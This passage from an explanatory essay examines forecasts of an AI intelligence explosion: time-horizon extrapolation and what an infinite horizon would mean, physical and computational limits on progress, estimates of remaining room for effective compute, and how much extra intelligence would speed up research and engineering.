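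The dates depend much more on whether successive improvements get easier or harder. In the earlier model, each doubling of AI's speedup of research takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the newer model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long if only the AI's judgement about which research to pursue improves. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 3.2 years at the earlier ratio and 26 years at the newer one. More chips and better coding would shorten the 26 years, and in 38% of the newer model's simulations the doublings still get faster. AI Futures Project acknowledges that both ratios rest partly on guesses.

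### What an infinite time horizon would mean

AI Futures Project estimates when AI could take over all the coding at an AI company by extrapolating METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models can complete. Its preferred curve goes to infinity at a finite date, because a future system that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

An infinite score sounds like infinite intelligence, but Ord shows that it can be something quite ordinary. Suppose a system completes a fraction $p$ of its tasks. On average it fails once in every

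$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

tasks. At 99% reliability that is one failure in 100 tasks, at 99.9% it is one in 1,000, and at 100% the run between failures is infinite. Nothing remarkable has to happen at the last step. A working pocket calculator is already there for adding two-digit numbers.

Even steady progress can look explosive when measured by how long a system goes between failures, as it did for the chess program Hutter imagined. If reliability rises in a straight line and reaches 100% after ten years, this measure becomes infinite at that point, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes.

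Ord says that time horizons behave somewhat like the run between failures. If a model has a constant chance $\lambda$ of a fatal mistake in each minute, it completes half of all tasks that last

$$h_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

minutes, and this is infinite only if $\lambda$ is zero. An infinite horizon would then mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, which are mostly software and other computer work. The system might still be bad at learning on the job or at having original ideas. Even at computer work there could be room for a better system that solved harder problems or used far less computing power.

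An infinite horizon would show even less if the rate of mistakes were not constant. A model that completed 60% of tasks at every length would have an infinite 50% horizon but would still fail 40% of the time. AI Futures Project prefers to interpret a model's horizon as the task length beyond which an employer would do better to hire a person. A model with an infinite horizon would then be the better choice at every length, but it could be so without being perfect, because people make mistakes too.

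METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, so nobody can use them to measure a time horizon approaching infinity. Partly for this reason, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on both models, wanted to instead extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) does this and puts the full automation of coding at a speed-up of about 20 times.

### Limits that no system can pass

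Whatever stops an explosion, some limits apply to every possible system. Genewein and colleagues sort them into six groups.

| Source of the limit | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals faster than light, erasing information without using energy, storing unlimited information in a finite space |
| Real time | Hurrying experiments that nobody can simulate accurately, such as those on living bodies or economies |
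| Physical manipulation | Building some arrangements of matter at all, and building the others instantly or for free |
| Ignorance and imprecision | Complete prediction and control, because knowledge has gaps and measurements have errors |
| Complexity theory | Solving some computable problems in a practical amount of time |
| Logic | Proving every true statement, or writing a program that answers every question |

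They warn that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligent system could perform a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. For example, erasing information always takes energy, but a doctor can't use that fact to work out whether some drug could keep cells young. Results from complexity theory mostly concern the worst case, and approximate solutions are often good enough in practice.

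The first noticeable limit would probably be the time that real-world tests take. Directly testing whether a treatment adds ten years to people's lives takes more than ten years. A more intelligent system might find an early sign in the blood that predicts the result, but somebody would have to wait for the full result at least once to learn whether the sign is reliable.

### The distance to the physical limits

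A few people have tried to estimate how far computing is from its physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, expresses the distance in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software quality. If a program needs half as many operations for the same result, that counts as a doubling of effective compute.

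| Source of improvement | Remaining room, as a factor |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 10¹² |
| Better chip technology | About 10⁶ |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | About 10⁵ |
| More chips, using all of the Sun's output | About 10¹⁴ |

Software alone could therefore increase effective compute about a trillion times. All three sources together could increase it by a factor of 10²³ on Earth, or 10³² with the Sun's entire energy output. Forethought leaves out regulation, cost and other human constraints, so growth could stop much sooner.

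The chip figure has the firmest basis. At room temperature, the physical limit is about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Forethought assumes that one arithmetic operation needs about ten erasures, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³, roughly three million times fewer. Chips of the present kind could improve only about 200-fold, which would leave them about 15,000 times below the physical limit. Computers that avoid erasing information might exceed even that limit, if anyone can build them.

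The software figure is much less certain. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, and guessed that a future model called GPT-6 would train on 10²⁹. If the two counts are comparable, people learn 100,000 times as efficiently as the model would. Brains are also not the best possible learners, since they evolved by trial and error and spend little of their time studying. Forethought multiplies by a further 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ to account for this, which gives a total between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵. It uses the middle of that range, although the ends differ by a factor of a million.

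Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a trillionfold improvement would take 25 years. An intelligence explosion would shorten that time but would not change how much improvement is possible.

These figures all measure computing power, not ability. Ord points out that many models of an intelligence explosion are really models of efficiency, in which the same AI workers become cheaper to run, so there are more of them. Even with unlimited effective compute, a system could do badly at tasks where nobody has a clear way to score the answers.

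### How much more intelligence would matter

One argument for expecting modest gains is that ability grows only with the logarithm of computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. By common estimates, training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-2, so Forethought's trillionfold room for software improvement would amount to three more jumps of that size, or fewer if one also counts GPT-4's better software. That would be a great deal of progress, but it would hardly make a system omniscient.

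Genewein and colleagues treat the logarithmic case as one possibility among several. If steady gains in ability require exponentially growing effective compute, progress will be slow. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it will grow exponentially too. The actual relationship may lie anywhere between these two. They estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. Under a logarithmic law, ability would then rise by the same amount each year.

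The size of such a step depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess engines have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, but Ord notes that the same progress is exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Altman himself held that the economic value of equal steps in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Someone who accepts the logarithmic relationship may therefore still expect enormous effects.

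In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked how much extra intelligence helps when other things are limited, such as data, laboratory time, regulatory approval and the speed of living cells. He expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is a tenfold acceleration by systems he imagined thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as people and working in millions of copies. He also thought intelligent systems would gradually find ways around many of the obstacles, though not around physical laws.

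*AI 2027*'s forecast contains a similar calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that their automated programmers speed up coding about a hundredfold, but AI research as a whole only fivefold, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for results. If a fraction $c$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/s}$$

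With $s = 100$, an overall speed-up of five implies that coding takes up about 81% of the work. Even if the programmers became infinitely fast, the overall speed-up would rise only from about 5 to 5.2. Once a system is very good at one part of a job, making it near-perfect at that part adds almost nothing until the other parts improve.

Others expect far larger gains. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, as expecting that a large population of superhuman AI agents would develop "truly sci-fi technologies" within a year or two, such as spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light and machines that build things molecule by molecule. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI systems would soon far surpass human experts once they had automated AI research. But whether they could then build such spacecraft in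 two years also depends on how hard the spacecraft are to build, unless the systems can do more or less anything. Forecasts like this rest on an assumption of near-perfection rather than an estimate of the difficulty.

Epoch AI recommends that researchers choose one technology, state how many AI workers there are and how capable and fast they are, and calculate how long those workers would need to build it. It suggests starting with AIs that merely match top human experts, since a billion smarter AIs could build anything a billion of those could. It knows of only one public attempt, in which Damon Binder designed a solar power system that robots could build and found that it could double in size in weeks.

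Engineers have sometimes succeeded at this kind of calculation long before anyone could build the thing. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived the equation for a rocket's motion and concluded that liquid fuel could take one into space and gunpowder could not. The starting mass for each kilogram that reaches a speed $v$ is

$$e^{v/u}$$

kilograms, where $u$ is the speed of the exhaust. Reaching orbit takes a $v$ of about 9.4 kilometres a second once air resistance and gravity are included. With hydrogen and oxygen, $u$ is about 4.4 and the rocket has to start with about 8.5 kilograms for each kilogram in orbit. With gunpowder, $u$ is at most about 1 and the figure is 12,000. More intelligence would not change the equation for gunpowder, but it could lead an engineer to a better fuel.
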